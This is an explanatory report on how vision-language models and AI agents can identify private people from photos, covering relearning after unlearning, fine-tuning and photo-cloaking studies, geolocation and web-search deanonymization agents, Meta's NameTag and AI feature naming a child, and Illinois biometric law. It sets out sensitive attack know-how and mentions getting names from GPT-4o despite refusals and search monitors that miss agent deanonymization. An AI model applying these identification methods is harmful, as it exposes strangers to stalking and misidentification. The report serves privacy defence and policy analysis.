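Developers keep training their models after release, and companies adapt open models to their own needs. If unlearning only makes a stored association harder to reach, this later training could make it accessible again, an effect researchers call relearning.

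Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *POPS*, report that a VLM's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about people it was meant to forget was 43.5% before unlearning, 40.2% afterwards and 42.9% after they tried to recover the information. Unlearning lowered accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, leaving it well above the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little forgetting to reverse. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the drop was larger and the recovery was less complete.

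Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence in *Where Identity Lives*. They made Qwen2.5-VL forget a group of invented people, retrained it on some of them and measured whether it also got better at questions about the rest. The effect on the rest matters because someone who already has Tansley's photo and details gains little by teaching them to a model. It would be much worse if training on other people restored the model's knowledge of her.

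The model answered 84% of questions about the group correctly before unlearning. The table shows its score afterwards and the average rise for the people left out of the further training. The last column estimates how much of the original drop that rise reverses, assuming those people started with the same score as the whole group.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Rise after further training | Share of the loss regained |
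|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 19.7 points | 45% |
| NPO | 60% | 8.7 points | 36% |
| KL minimisation | 72% | 4.3 points | 36% |
| Gradient difference | 54% | 4.7 points | 16% |
| PAVA | 36% | 2.3 points | 5% |

Ko and colleagues' own method, PAVA, changes only certain early and middle layers of the language model, where they found most of the stored facts, and trains the model to keep describing the person's hair, clothes and surroundings. PAVA lowered the score more than the other methods, and the score recovered the least afterward. But it also reduced correct answers about retained people from 83.4% to 74.9%. The results come from a single run on invented people with tidy profiles, and Ko and colleagues warn that passing this test does not certify removal.

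Any measure of relearning has to take the initial forgetting into account. The score rose by slightly fewer points after KL minimisation than after gradient difference, but KL minimisation had removed only 12 points, and more than a third of them came back.

A recovery test also needs a comparison model, because further training can add knowledge that a model never had. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes a standard proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues, which gives the same further training to a model that was never trained on the forgotten data and checks whether the unlearned model does better. In their experiments on image models, training on retained data alone restored the forgotten knowledge for most unlearning methods, but did not produce it in models retrained without the forgotten data. The tests of VLMs by Ko and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues lack this comparison.

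### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied relearning more thoroughly in text models than in VLMs. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that harmless training data can restore forgotten content even when the data contains none of it. The paper attributes this to syntax. In one example, training on questions about other fictional authors brought back the names of forgotten ones because the questions had a similar structure. If VLMs behave the same way, a school that trained a model to match its own staff photos to names could accidentally restore the forgotten names of people outside the school.

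When Lin and colleagues trained their VLMs on unrelated pictures, the models did not relearn the forgotten celebrities and became worse at naming the others. This is compatible with the earlier finding because those pictures had little in common with questions about faces.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why forgetting reverses so easily. A model's internal vectors vary a lot in a few directions, which many kinds of text share, and only slightly in thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the vectors in the shared directions. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that further training reverses in direction $k$ is about

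$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the vectors vary in that direction, $T$ is the amount of further training and $c$ is a constant. Suppose training reverses 90% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training would reverse only about 2%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that changes only the directions that are not shared. They tested it on hazardous cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. RMU reduced the score to 28.7%, but training on related facts raised it again to 54.6%. When they added their method to two other techniques, the score fell to 25.9% and the same training raised it only to 31.6%, with little loss of general knowledge.

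A model could also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) designed a defence meant to avoid this. Before release, the developer simulates the kind of training that might bring the facts back and trains the model to keep them suppressed. An undefended copy goes through the same simulated training, and the defended model has to match that copy on everything it should remember, so it can still change as it would under ordinary training.

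Averaged across three unlearning methods, two benchmarks and two models, the defence reduced relearning by 28.8 percentage points when further training included some of the forgotten facts, and by 9.9 points when it used only ordinary instructions. The defended models also learned new tasks slightly better than undefended ones. In one experiment, the full method scored 85.16% on a new task, compared with 82.03% with no defence and 78.91% for a version that instead matched an unchanged copy of the model.

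One of the benchmarks tests facts about real people that the models learned in their original training, so it is more relevant to Tansley than benchmarks about invented authors. Gradient difference reduced one Llama model's score on these facts from 91.92% to zero. After training on a thousand ordinary instructions, the score rose to 33.33% without the defence and 9.88% with it. Part of the rise may have been a return to normal guessing, because the questions were multiple-choice and a model that knew none of the facts would still get some right by chance.

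Relearning can also look mild because the unlearning method barely changed the model in the first place. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 methods by how much each changed the model's sensitivity to different kinds of text. Methods with similar forgetting scores could change almost nothing, affect mainly the target, or damage the model generally. On one Llama model, RMU counted as partly focused because it changed sensitivity to hazardous text by 7.05%, but it changed sensitivity to harmless text from the same fields almost as much, by 6.04%. For Tansley, the nearest equivalent of that harmless text would be captions about other bowls champions.

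### Open weights and hosted models

The risk of relearning depends on who controls the model. Users of a hosted model send questions to the developer's servers and never receive the weights, so they can't retrain it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, whether to restore what was removed or for an unrelated project. Xiao and colleagues consider relearning the most relevant practical threat to unlearning in open models.

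None of the methods that *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested on a text model withstood further training on related material, and for the older methods even training on Wikipedia articles restored the original scores. But a developer who keeps the weights can save the change that unlearning made and add it back after each round of training. Adding it back still lowered the score on the forgotten material, even when the training had included that material. This takes very little compute, so a hosting company could do it after every update and each time a business customer adapts the model with its own data.

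A developer who releases a model openly can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so removal has to happen before the first release, when Tansley may not know the model exists. Some users will also compress the model to run on smaller machines, and Ataee and Triantafillou cite research in which compression alone restored supposedly forgotten knowledge.

Defences such as those of Xiao et al. and Li et al. are most useful for open models, because they make accidental recovery less likely and deliberate recovery harder. They can't stop a stalker who has photos of Tansley from training an open model to name her, since that would work even on a model that had never been able to identify her.

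Hosting the model does not protect her from the remaining knowledge that IDUnlearn-Bench measures, because those tests use only questions and pictures that any user could send. If the model still gives her name when asked who the secretary of Holmbeck Primary is, the man can get it without access to the weights. When the hosting company discovers this, it can at least add refusals for such questions and try unlearning again.

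## Can a model identify someone it has never stored?

Even if unlearning removes everything about Moira Tansley from a model's weights, the man on the train can still supply the missing information himself or give the model tools to find it.

### A labelled photo in the prompt

The man could put the bowls club's captioned photo in the prompt beside his own. A model retrained without Tansley's data could compare the two faces just as well, so even perfect unlearning would not prevent this.

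Models can also connect a face to much more than a name. *MultiPriv* used invented people, who could not have been in any model's original training data, and linked their faces and names to sensitive facts. About 60% of the widely used VLMs it tested could reason about an individual in this way, with accuracy of up to 80%, though a typical model may do considerably worse.

A system can find the reference photos automatically through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database and adds the results to the prompt before the model answers. If Holmbeck Primary connected a VLM to its staff records, the system might name Tansley from a photo even though the model's training data didn't include her.

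*Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes altering each retrieved image before the model receives it. If $I$ is the original image and $I'$ the altered one, the altering network learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{utility}}(I, I') + \lambda\, L_{\text{privacy}}(I, I').$$

The first term measures how much useful content the alteration destroys, the second measures how much of the person's identity remains, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The alteration could stop the model from matching the man's photo to the school's portrait of Tansley. But if the caption says "Moira Tansley, school secretary" and the man's photo shows her lanyard, the model can connect the two without using her face.

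### Teaching a model a new face

Someone with more photos of a person can fine-tune an open model on them. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who gathers a person's photos from social media, writes captions that include private details, and puts the fine-tuned model online. Anyone with a new photo of that person can then ask the model who it is.

Their dataset covers seven kinds of photo: people alone, or with their belongings, partner, family, friends, classmates or colleagues. Each kind has ten people, with about 25 photos of each person. The researchers held back some of these photos for testing. They added synthetic images of the same people to the training photos, as an attacker might.

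After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly identified people photographed alone, or gave an identity-related detail about them, in 94.00% of tests that asked only for a description. In the Idiap benchmark, the same model had done no better than chance at comparing two faces. A model that cannot reliably match a face to a reference photo can therefore still learn to recognize that face from training.

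With more pointed questions, the rate was 95.21%, but this doesn't measure how often the model named the person, because some questions already contained the name ("What is Maya doing in this moment of troubleshooting?") and a correct job title could count as a success. The measures also don't cover strangers, so the fine-tuned model might identify them as Maya too.

Miao and colleagues then tried to protect people by altering their photos before the attacker collected them. Let $z$ be the vectors that the language model receives for the original photo, $z'$ the vectors for the altered photo, and $\bar z$ the original vectors reversed and rescaled. The method changes each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to notice, and looks for changes that reduce

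$$e^{10\cos(z',\,z)}-\log\frac{\cos(z',\,\bar z)+1}{2}.$$

The full formula adds a small constant inside the logarithm for stability. The first term is large when the altered photo still resembles the original to the model, and the second is large when the altered photo is far from the opposite. A model fine-tuned on such photos associates the name with the displaced vectors. An ordinary new photo of the person produces different vectors, so the model doesn't give the name.

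The table shows the attacker's success rate on photos of people alone.

| Share of training photos altered | Description requests | Pointed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.00% | 95.21% |
| 20% | 84.62% | 89.14% |
| 40% | 83.59% | 85.14% |
| 60% | 58.57% | 75.96% |
| 80% | 50.69% | 66.49% |
| All | 2.14% | 7.19% |

The protection is excellent when it covers every photo and poor otherwise. If an attacker has 25 photos and Tansley has altered 20 of them, the other five are enough for the attack to work about half the time. She can't alter the photo that the bowls club has already posted, or any that the man takes himself.

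An attacker can also clean up altered photos before training. Blurring them raised the success rate on description requests from 2.14% to as much as 32.40%. DiffPure, a tool that uses an image generator to remove such alterations, raised it to 28.15%. Both rates are far below 94%. Some of the successes after blurring may not have involved recognition, because the model tended to repeat what it had learned whatever the new photo showed.

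The alterations worked about as well on two other models, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but Miao and colleagues computed new ones for each model. Tansley would not know which model an attacker was going to use.

### Altering photos to hide bodily traits

Altering a photo can also make a model reveal less when it describes the person shown. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight, the same five traits as in the PRISM benchmark. They compared a model's internal vectors for answers that mention these traits with those for answers that omit them. The average difference gave them a direction toward omitting the traits, and they searched for small pixel changes that would push the model in that direction.

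When the alterations targeted only descriptions, they reduced mentions of the traits by 59.8% in LLaVA-1.5, 69.4% in Qwen2.5-VL and 85.9% in InternVL3. They also made the images less useful, lowering InternVL3's accuracy on general questions about them from 60.6% to 45.5%.

Anyone can ask a model to describe a photo on a public website or ask it a direct question such as "What is this person's race?", so an alteration to the photo has to protect against both. One alteration designed for both was less effective against each than an alteration designed for that one alone. In LLaVA-1.5, it reduced mentions of such details in descriptions by 47.8% and raised the refusal rate for direct questions from 2.8% to 53.2%.

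The effect on commercial models was much weaker. Alterations computed on the two open models reduced GPT-4o's mentions of the traits by 20.3% and 26.1%, while random noise of the same strength reduced them by 13.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither reduction exceeded 6.2%.

PrivMark disturbs face recognition, although it isn't designed to hide who someone is. In a test with a face recognition network, 48% of the faces that the software could still detect fell below a common threshold for matching the original photo, so about half would still match. Xing and colleagues warn that their measurements don't support presenting the method to users as a privacy guarantee. They tested it against ordinary use of a model, including the compression that websites apply to images, but not against someone who knows about the alteration and tries to undo it.

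### Clues in the scene

A model that has no reference photo of a person and has not memorized their face can still use the rest of the image for clues about them. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which VLMs inferred private attributes with 76.4% accuracy from images that showed no people.

Location is the clue researchers have studied most. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 VLMs on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images that resemble social media posts.

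Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, studied more private pictures. They took 500 photos in California with iPhones, many of them staged selfies and scenes around homes, and asked 13 models "Where is it?". California's privacy law treats a location as especially sensitive if it places someone within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres). The models built for step-by-step reasoning got that close with 11.61% of their first guesses. With three guesses, the figure was 14.95%, and GPT-5 reached 22.03%.

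These rates are low, but without the Claude models they were about twice those of 268 people who had no special training but could search the internet. The Claude models seldom gave an address in the required form, perhaps because they often declined, so Luo and colleagues excluded them from that comparison. The models had more trouble locating photos taken at home than photos of people elsewhere.

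Search tools seem to help models work out where a photo was taken. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization* reports that OpenAI's o3 had a median error of 5.46 km on the California photos, and 1.09 km on a nationwide set of people photographed at private homes when it could search the web and zoom in. The photos differ, so the tools may not account for the whole improvement. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that adds image retrieval and splits a photo into parts. It also cites evidence that a conversation over several turns often reveals more about a location than a single question.

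A location alone does not identify anyone, but combining it with other details in the image can. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers almost exactly one square kilometre, which in a suburb might contain 3,000 people but only one primary school. If the model can also tell from a lanyard that a woman in the image works in a school office, the 3,000 candidates become two or three, and the school's website probably lists them.

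### Agents that search the web

An agent can do that last step itself. Most measurements of agents that identify people start from text instead of photos, but they show how little information an agent needs. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) collected online profiles whose owners were known and used a language model to remove names, handles and other unique identifiers. It then gave the remaining description to an agent with web search and asked who the person was. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers withheld the agent and its prompts to prevent misuse.

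*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested a Gemini agent on the supposedly anonymous search histories that AOL released in a well-known privacy failure. The agent received only the histories and searched the web for public records that matched them. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm by hand. It identified each person by combining hints about their job, region and affiliations until only one person fitted all of them, although no single query in the histories was enough to identify anyone.

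A VLM lets the same method start from a photo, because it can turn the picture into a written description such as "a woman of about sixty, school office lanyard, crest with a heron, platform sign for Holmbeck". The remaining task is the one these agents already perform. It is harder to say how often the whole process would succeed, since a private person's photo usually contains fewer clues than years of posts or searches, and each step can fail.

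### When a face search engine does the recognising

A face search engine makes most of those steps unnecessary. In 2024, two Harvard students modified Meta's smart glasses to capture people's faces automatically and run them through such engines, including PimEyes, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*. Because the engines recognised the faces, the demonstration did not depend on a VLM having learned them.

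A VLM can help with the search results. Suppose an engine returns ten pages, one of which shows Tansley. At the accuracy Qwen2-VL-7B had on LFW, a model that compared her photo with those on the other nine pages would wrongly accept about 0.6 of them on average. The true figure would probably be higher, because a search engine returns lookalikes. But the engine has already reduced millions of faces to ten, which the VLM could not have done. The VLM can now read the pages to find which woman works at a school near the train line.

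Meta's own project also relied on dedicated face recognition. On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed a feature called NameTag in the glasses' companion app. The feature was inactive, but people had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* reports that it could capture faces through the glasses and alert the wearer when one reappeared. A researcher who reviewed the code said it was not sending biometric data to Meta.

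NameTag converts each face into a template and compares it with templates on the wearer's phone. If those templates include only people the wearer has met, the feature is a memory aid, like the lists of friends that some blind users want. But The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* explains that the database was set up to receive updates from Meta. The company could therefore, in principle, have added people the wearer had never seen.

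Meta removed the code the next day. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that the new version of the app contained none of the face recognition libraries. Dellinger's *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* (2026) reports that Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, had complained that WIRED took too long to mention that the feature was switched off, and had said the company had made no final decision about it.

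In September, parents in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action over NameTag and Meta's use of children's photos to train AI models. Meta says the suit has no merit. Three senators had already asked Meta in March to explain its plans for face recognition in the glasses, while acknowledging that it might help blind people (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026). In October, Markey and Ron Wyden opened a broader inquiry into allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and that Meta trains AI on them (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). They gave Meta until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

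Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police and has faced lawsuits over its database, is testing a tool called InquiryIQ. Once Clearview's software has matched a face, InquiryIQ can search the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, which summarises a September 2026 WIRED report. Clearview says the tool is a prototype, that police do not yet have it, and that a human would have to verify its findings.

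Here too, the face search engine identifies the person and the AI assistant adds more information about them, which makes a wrong match more dangerous. If the engine confuses Tansley with a woman wanted for fraud, the assistant will find Tansley's real employer and address, and these accurate details could make the false match more convincing.

### A child named without a face match

A system can also name a person in a picture without recognising the face. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a video that a mother in Utah posted in September 2026 of herself and her young daughter singing in the car. The video showed the girl's face, but the mother had not said her daughter's name, and she told Dupré that none of her posts on the account gave it. Meta's AI feature on Facebook still suggested that the mother ask, "Who's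 the child passenger?"

When she selected the suggested question, the system named the girl in the video and also her sister. It appears to have found the names in years of posts by relatives, including the girls' grandmother. In response to another suggested question, the system gave the children's ages, which it worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements.

The sister's name suggests that the system started from the mother's account. It could tell whose video it was, look for that person's children and read what her family had written. If so, the model only had to notice a child in the car and then read and combine posts, so Meta could delete every face stored in the model without changing the answer.

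The family also couldn't have prevented this by being careful with one account. Even if Tansley never posts anything, an agent that reads her niece's page can use a message like "Happy birthday Auntie Moira, best school secretary in Holmbeck!" to help identify her.

### Controls on search tools

Since the missing information comes from outside the model, some of the most useful controls are outside it too. A search company can refuse to match faces, as Google's reverse image search largely does, which blocks the easiest way to get from a stranger's face to a web page about them. But an agent can still search for the crest on the stranger's jumper, and anyone can run openly available face recognition software on portraits downloaded from a staff page.

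A face search engine could let people opt out, but to keep Tansley out of its results, it would have to store a template of her face so that it could recognise her in every new photo it collected. If it only deleted its existing photos of her, she could reappear the next time it scanned the bowls club's website. She would also have to find and contact each engine separately.

*Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to search with images, recommends limits on how often an agent can use its tools, filters for images that identify people, and human oversight when the stakes are high. It does not test these measures against someone trying to identify a stranger. Limits on tool use would hinder a company trying to name everyone in a crowd, but would hardly affect someone trying to identify one person,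 since a few searches may be enough.

A developer can check an agent's searches as well as its answers. An agent might open the school's staff page, compare Tansley's face with the portraits, and then decline to name her in its final answer. A check on the answer alone would count this as a success, even though the user may be able to see the staff page in the agent's list of sources.

The monitor would miss most of the problem if it judged each search separately, because "Primary school crest with a heron" and "Holmbeck Primary staff" are both reasonable searches. It would need to account for the fact that both followed from a photo of a stranger and the question "Who is this?". Even then, the man could ask the model only which school the crest belongs to and look up the staff page himself.

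## What does Illinois biometric law require?

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) lets people sue a company that scans their faces without written consent (Illinois General Assembly, 2008). Ferrero's *Identifiable to Whom?* (2025) calls it the country's most powerful law on biometric data. In most of the US, developers decide for themselves whether to filter faces out of training data, teach a model to refuse to identify people, or monitor an agent's searches.

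Legislators passed BIPA when shops and school cafeterias were trying out fingerprint payments. They reasoned that people can change a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint. The law doesn't mention AI, so courts have to decide whether it covers what a VLM does with a photo. Suppose Moira Tansley lives and works in Illinois.

### What the Act covers

BIPA protects biometric identifiers and biometric information. A "biometric identifier" is a fingerprint, a voiceprint, a scan of the retina or iris, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". Photographs and physical descriptions, such as hair colour, do not count. "Biometric information" is information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". Information derived from an excluded item, such as a photograph, does not count.

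The bowls club can therefore keep its photo of Tansley without her written consent, but a company that measures her face from that photo may need her consent. The developer could argue that anything computed from a photograph is "derived from" an excluded item and so is also excluded. But according to the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a federal appeals court in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019) treated making a face template from uploaded photos as exactly the harm BIPA was meant to prevent.

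The Act applies to companies and individuals but not to state or local government agencies. It imposes five duties on anyone who handles the data.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Publish a schedule for destroying the data once its purpose is served, or three years after the person's last contact with the company if that is sooner | A warrant or subpoena can override the schedule |
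| Consent | Before collecting data, tell the person in writing what it is, why it is needed and for how long, and get a written release | None |
| Profit | Do not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data | None, even with consent |
| Disclosure | Do not pass the data on | Consent, a financial transaction the person requested, a legal requirement or a warrant |
| Security | Take reasonable care by the industry's standards, and protect the data at least as well as other sensitive information | None |

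### What a violation costs

A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. They can also recover legal fees, and a court can order a company to change its practices.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued a theme park for taking her son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, so Tansley would not have to prove that the man on the train had followed her home. Federal courts are stricter about some claims. The Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim about the lack of a data policy because the plaintiff had not shown how this harmed him in particular.

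In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a case about a restaurant worker's fingerprint scans, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. Applied to AI training, that rule could have led to ruinous damages for developers. The small CLIP models that Hintersdorf and colleagues trained went through each photo 50 times. If each pass counted as a negligent scan, at $1,000 per violation, a single photo of Tansley could have cost $50,000.

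In August 2024, the legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method owes that person at most one recovery. This would reduce Tansley's $50,000 to $1,000. She might still claim twice if a court decided that training on her photo and later processing the man's photo were different methods of collection.

Courts then disagreed about whether the amendment applied to pending cases. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages available, not what counts as a violation, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois, but Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds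 BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that state appellate courts had not yet ruled and might disagree.

Damages can still be very large when a company has scanned millions of people. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over software that suggested whom to tag in photos, 9to5Mac reports. Google paid about $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, according to Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026).

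Clearview AI, the face search company, reached a more unusual settlement in 2024. According to the law firm Benesch, the settlement resolved twelve class actions by giving the people Clearview had scanned a stake in the company's future growth, so their payout depends on how well its business does. The stake was 23%, and a federal judge approved the deal in March 2025.

### Collecting the photos

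A VLM developer has its best defence at the first step. BIPA excludes photographs, and downloading one doesn't measure anybody's face.

Plaintiffs have argued that the photos are only a means of getting facial geometry. In one suit, Illinois residents alleged that OpenAI took facial geometry from scraped photos to train its image generator DALL-E (Knowing Machines' *PM v. OpenAI*). Another suit challenged the storage site Photobucket's plan to sell users' old photos, and the face and iris data in them, for AI training (Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data*). To win under BIPA, such plaintiffs would have to show that somebody scanned the faces.

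IBM measured faces in about a million photos from the website Flickr for its Diversity in Faces dataset, released in 2019. Illinois residents whose photos were in the dataset sued IBM, as well as Microsoft and Amazon for downloading it. In 2022, a federal court in Washington State ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because BIPA doesn't apply to conduct outside Illinois, and the two companies had not used the dataset mainly in Illinois. A developer that downloads and trains on Tansley's photo in another state could make the same argument, even if training scans her face.

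Developers who locate faces in order to blur them, as CommonPool's did, probably don't need consent to do so. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit found that the coordinates Facebook had recorded for the plaintiff's face in each photo could not identify him.

### Computing features from a face

The image encoder then turns the photo into vectors. The hardest legal question about VLMs is probably whether this is a "scan of face geometry", and the closest answer is in *Zellmer*.

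Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. For each face in a photo, Facebook's software made a cropped image, straightened it and computed a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends, then deleted the signature. The trial judge ruled against Zellmer, reasoning that Facebook couldn't be expected to get consent from strangers. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which includes people who have never dealt with the company. Zellmer still lost, because the judges concluded that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone and that Facebook's signatures couldn't identify him.

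A VLM developer can make much the same argument, because an encoder's vectors don't directly record the distance between someone's eyes, and a hosted model doesn't need to keep the vectors after it answers. Converting a picture into numbers doesn't necessarily break the law either. In 2024, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a suit over codes that the social network X computed from images to detect nudity, because the plaintiff had not alleged that the codes identified anyone (Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*).

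Tansley's lawyers could reply that the Ninth Circuit relied on the evidence in one case, where a Facebook product manager had stated that the company couldn't identify non-users from their signatures. Zellmer's main answer was that a signature could predict age and gender, and the software had once matched him to a woman. Tansley would have much better evidence, because Sony and colleagues matched faces using only a VLM's encoder.

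The result in *Zellmer* also depended on what else Facebook held. The same kind of signature could identify a Facebook user, because the company had a template of that user to compare it with. Similarly, a VLM's vectors might not be enough to name Tansley by themselves, but might be enough if the prompt included the bowls club's captioned photo. A court would have to decide whether to consider the vectors alone or everything the system can combine them with.

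A federal judge in Illinois has not ruled out the second approach. Apple's Photos app computes "faceprints" to group pictures of the same person, without attaching names. On 5 June 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel let a suit over this proceed as a class action. She treated it as an open question whether Apple could identify its users from the faceprints, "alone or in combination with users' personal information", the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9 reports. The class could include 6.5 million people. If each person recovered damages only once, the total would be $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion. The judge has not yet decided whether Apple broke the law.

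Two cases about event photos show that the particular software matters. In February 2026, a judge allowed Illinois graduates to sue as a class over face recognition that a company used to sort ceremony photos by person for sale (Law360's *Illinois Graduate Class Certified In BIPA Case Against Ceremony Photographer* (2026)). Two months later, another judge dismissed a suit over a photo-sharing service at Northwestern University because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the service collected biometric data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). Tansley's lawyers would need to explain in some detail how a VLM processes a face.

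### Storing a link between face and name

If training teaches the model to connect Tansley's face with her name, the weights may contain "biometric information". The definition covers information regardless of how a company converts or stores it, which could include a link spread across billions of weights. The link also meets the requirement that the information be used to identify someone, since its only obvious use is to identify her.

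The developer could answer that nobody can find a scan of her face in the weights. It could add that the model learned from a photograph and a caption, which anyone may keep. If a court had already accepted that the encoder's vectors weren't biometric identifiers, the link couldn't be biometric information either, because biometric information must by definition be based on an identifier.

A plaintiff would also have to prove that the model had learned her face. This would be difficult for someone with one captioned photo in the training data and much easier for a film star.

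If she did prove it, the consequences for the developer would go well beyond $1,000. Charging for access to the model might count as profiting from her data, which BIPA forbids even with consent. Publishing the weights might count as disclosing it. I know of no ruling

 that applies either rule to a model's weights.

### Answering the man on the train

When the man uploads his photo to a hosted VLM, the developer's servers compute new vectors from Tansley's face. If those vectors count as a face scan, the developer needs her written release, which the man can't sign for her. The trial judge in *Zellmer* had worried about this problem, but the Ninth Circuit held that courts must apply BIPA's wording even when the results seem unreasonable.

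Recent suits against AI developers mostly concern editing images of users' own faces rather than identifying people. In October 2026, a Grok user named Cesar Padilla sued SpaceXAI, alleging that the chatbot captured his biometrics when he uploaded selfies and asked for a professional headshot (MediaPost, *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy*, 2026). Cities 92.9 reports a similar suit in Cook County over photo editing in Google's Gemini. A developer could avoid such claims by asking users to sign a release when they sign up, but the release wouldn't cover strangers in their photos.

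In a broader suit, filed on 4 September 2026, the law firm Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026) accuses Meta of using faces from Facebook and Instagram without consent to build both face recognition and generative AI. The plaintiffs say Meta intended the face recognition for its glasses, according to *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026).

The developer has a much stronger legal position if the model runs on the man's own device. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung, whose Gallery app makes face templates on users' phones and groups photos by person. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) explains that a company must have some control over biometric data to "possess" or "collect" it, and that supplying the software is not enough. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that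 Samsung could access the templates or that the templates ever left the phones. In the Apple case, by contrast, the plaintiffs say the app automatically uploaded faceprints to Apple's cloud storage.

By the same reasoning, a developer that releases an open model probably isn't responsible under BIPA for photos that other people process with it. The man might be responsible, because the Act applies to individuals too, but Tansley would first have to identify him. The ruling also gives developers a legal reason to move face processing onto users' devices, where developers are least able to detect or stop misuse.

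### Would refusal or unlearning reduce liability?

A company must get consent before it collects biometric data. If a developer unlawfully scanned Tansley's face during training, she could claim damages even if the model had always refused to name her or the developer had since removed its ability to identify her.

A model's refusal to name people also does little to show that its data falls outside the Act. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a case about the Photos app, Apple argued that it didn't use its face scans to identify anyone, but the judge held in an early ruling that it was enough if the scans could identify someone. An appeals court vacated the ruling for other reasons, but the Ninth Circuit found its reasoning persuasive. The developer of a VLM that refuses to name people is in a similar position to Apple, and experiments like Webster and Furon's, which got names from GPT-4o despite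 its usual refusals, would help a plaintiff show that the model could identify people.

Refusing to identify Tansley may still prevent further violations. If the stored link is biometric information, telling the man her name could count as disclosing it without her consent.

Unlearning could help a developer meet its duty to destroy data. The deadline is hard to apply to Tansley because she has never had contact with the company, but the developer would still need some way to remove her data. Sun and colleagues found that some facts can survive unlearning, so a court would have to decide how much a model must forget before the data counts as destroyed.

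Finding the data to unlearn could create new liability. A developer that searched its training images for Tansley's face would have to make a template of every other face it checked, and those people wouldn't have signed a release. Asking her for photos and written consent would be safer. Blurring faces before training would be legally safer still, because the encoder can't extract much geometry from a blurred face.

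### Texas and California

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, but breaking it can still be very expensive, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), and Google later settled for $1.375 billion.

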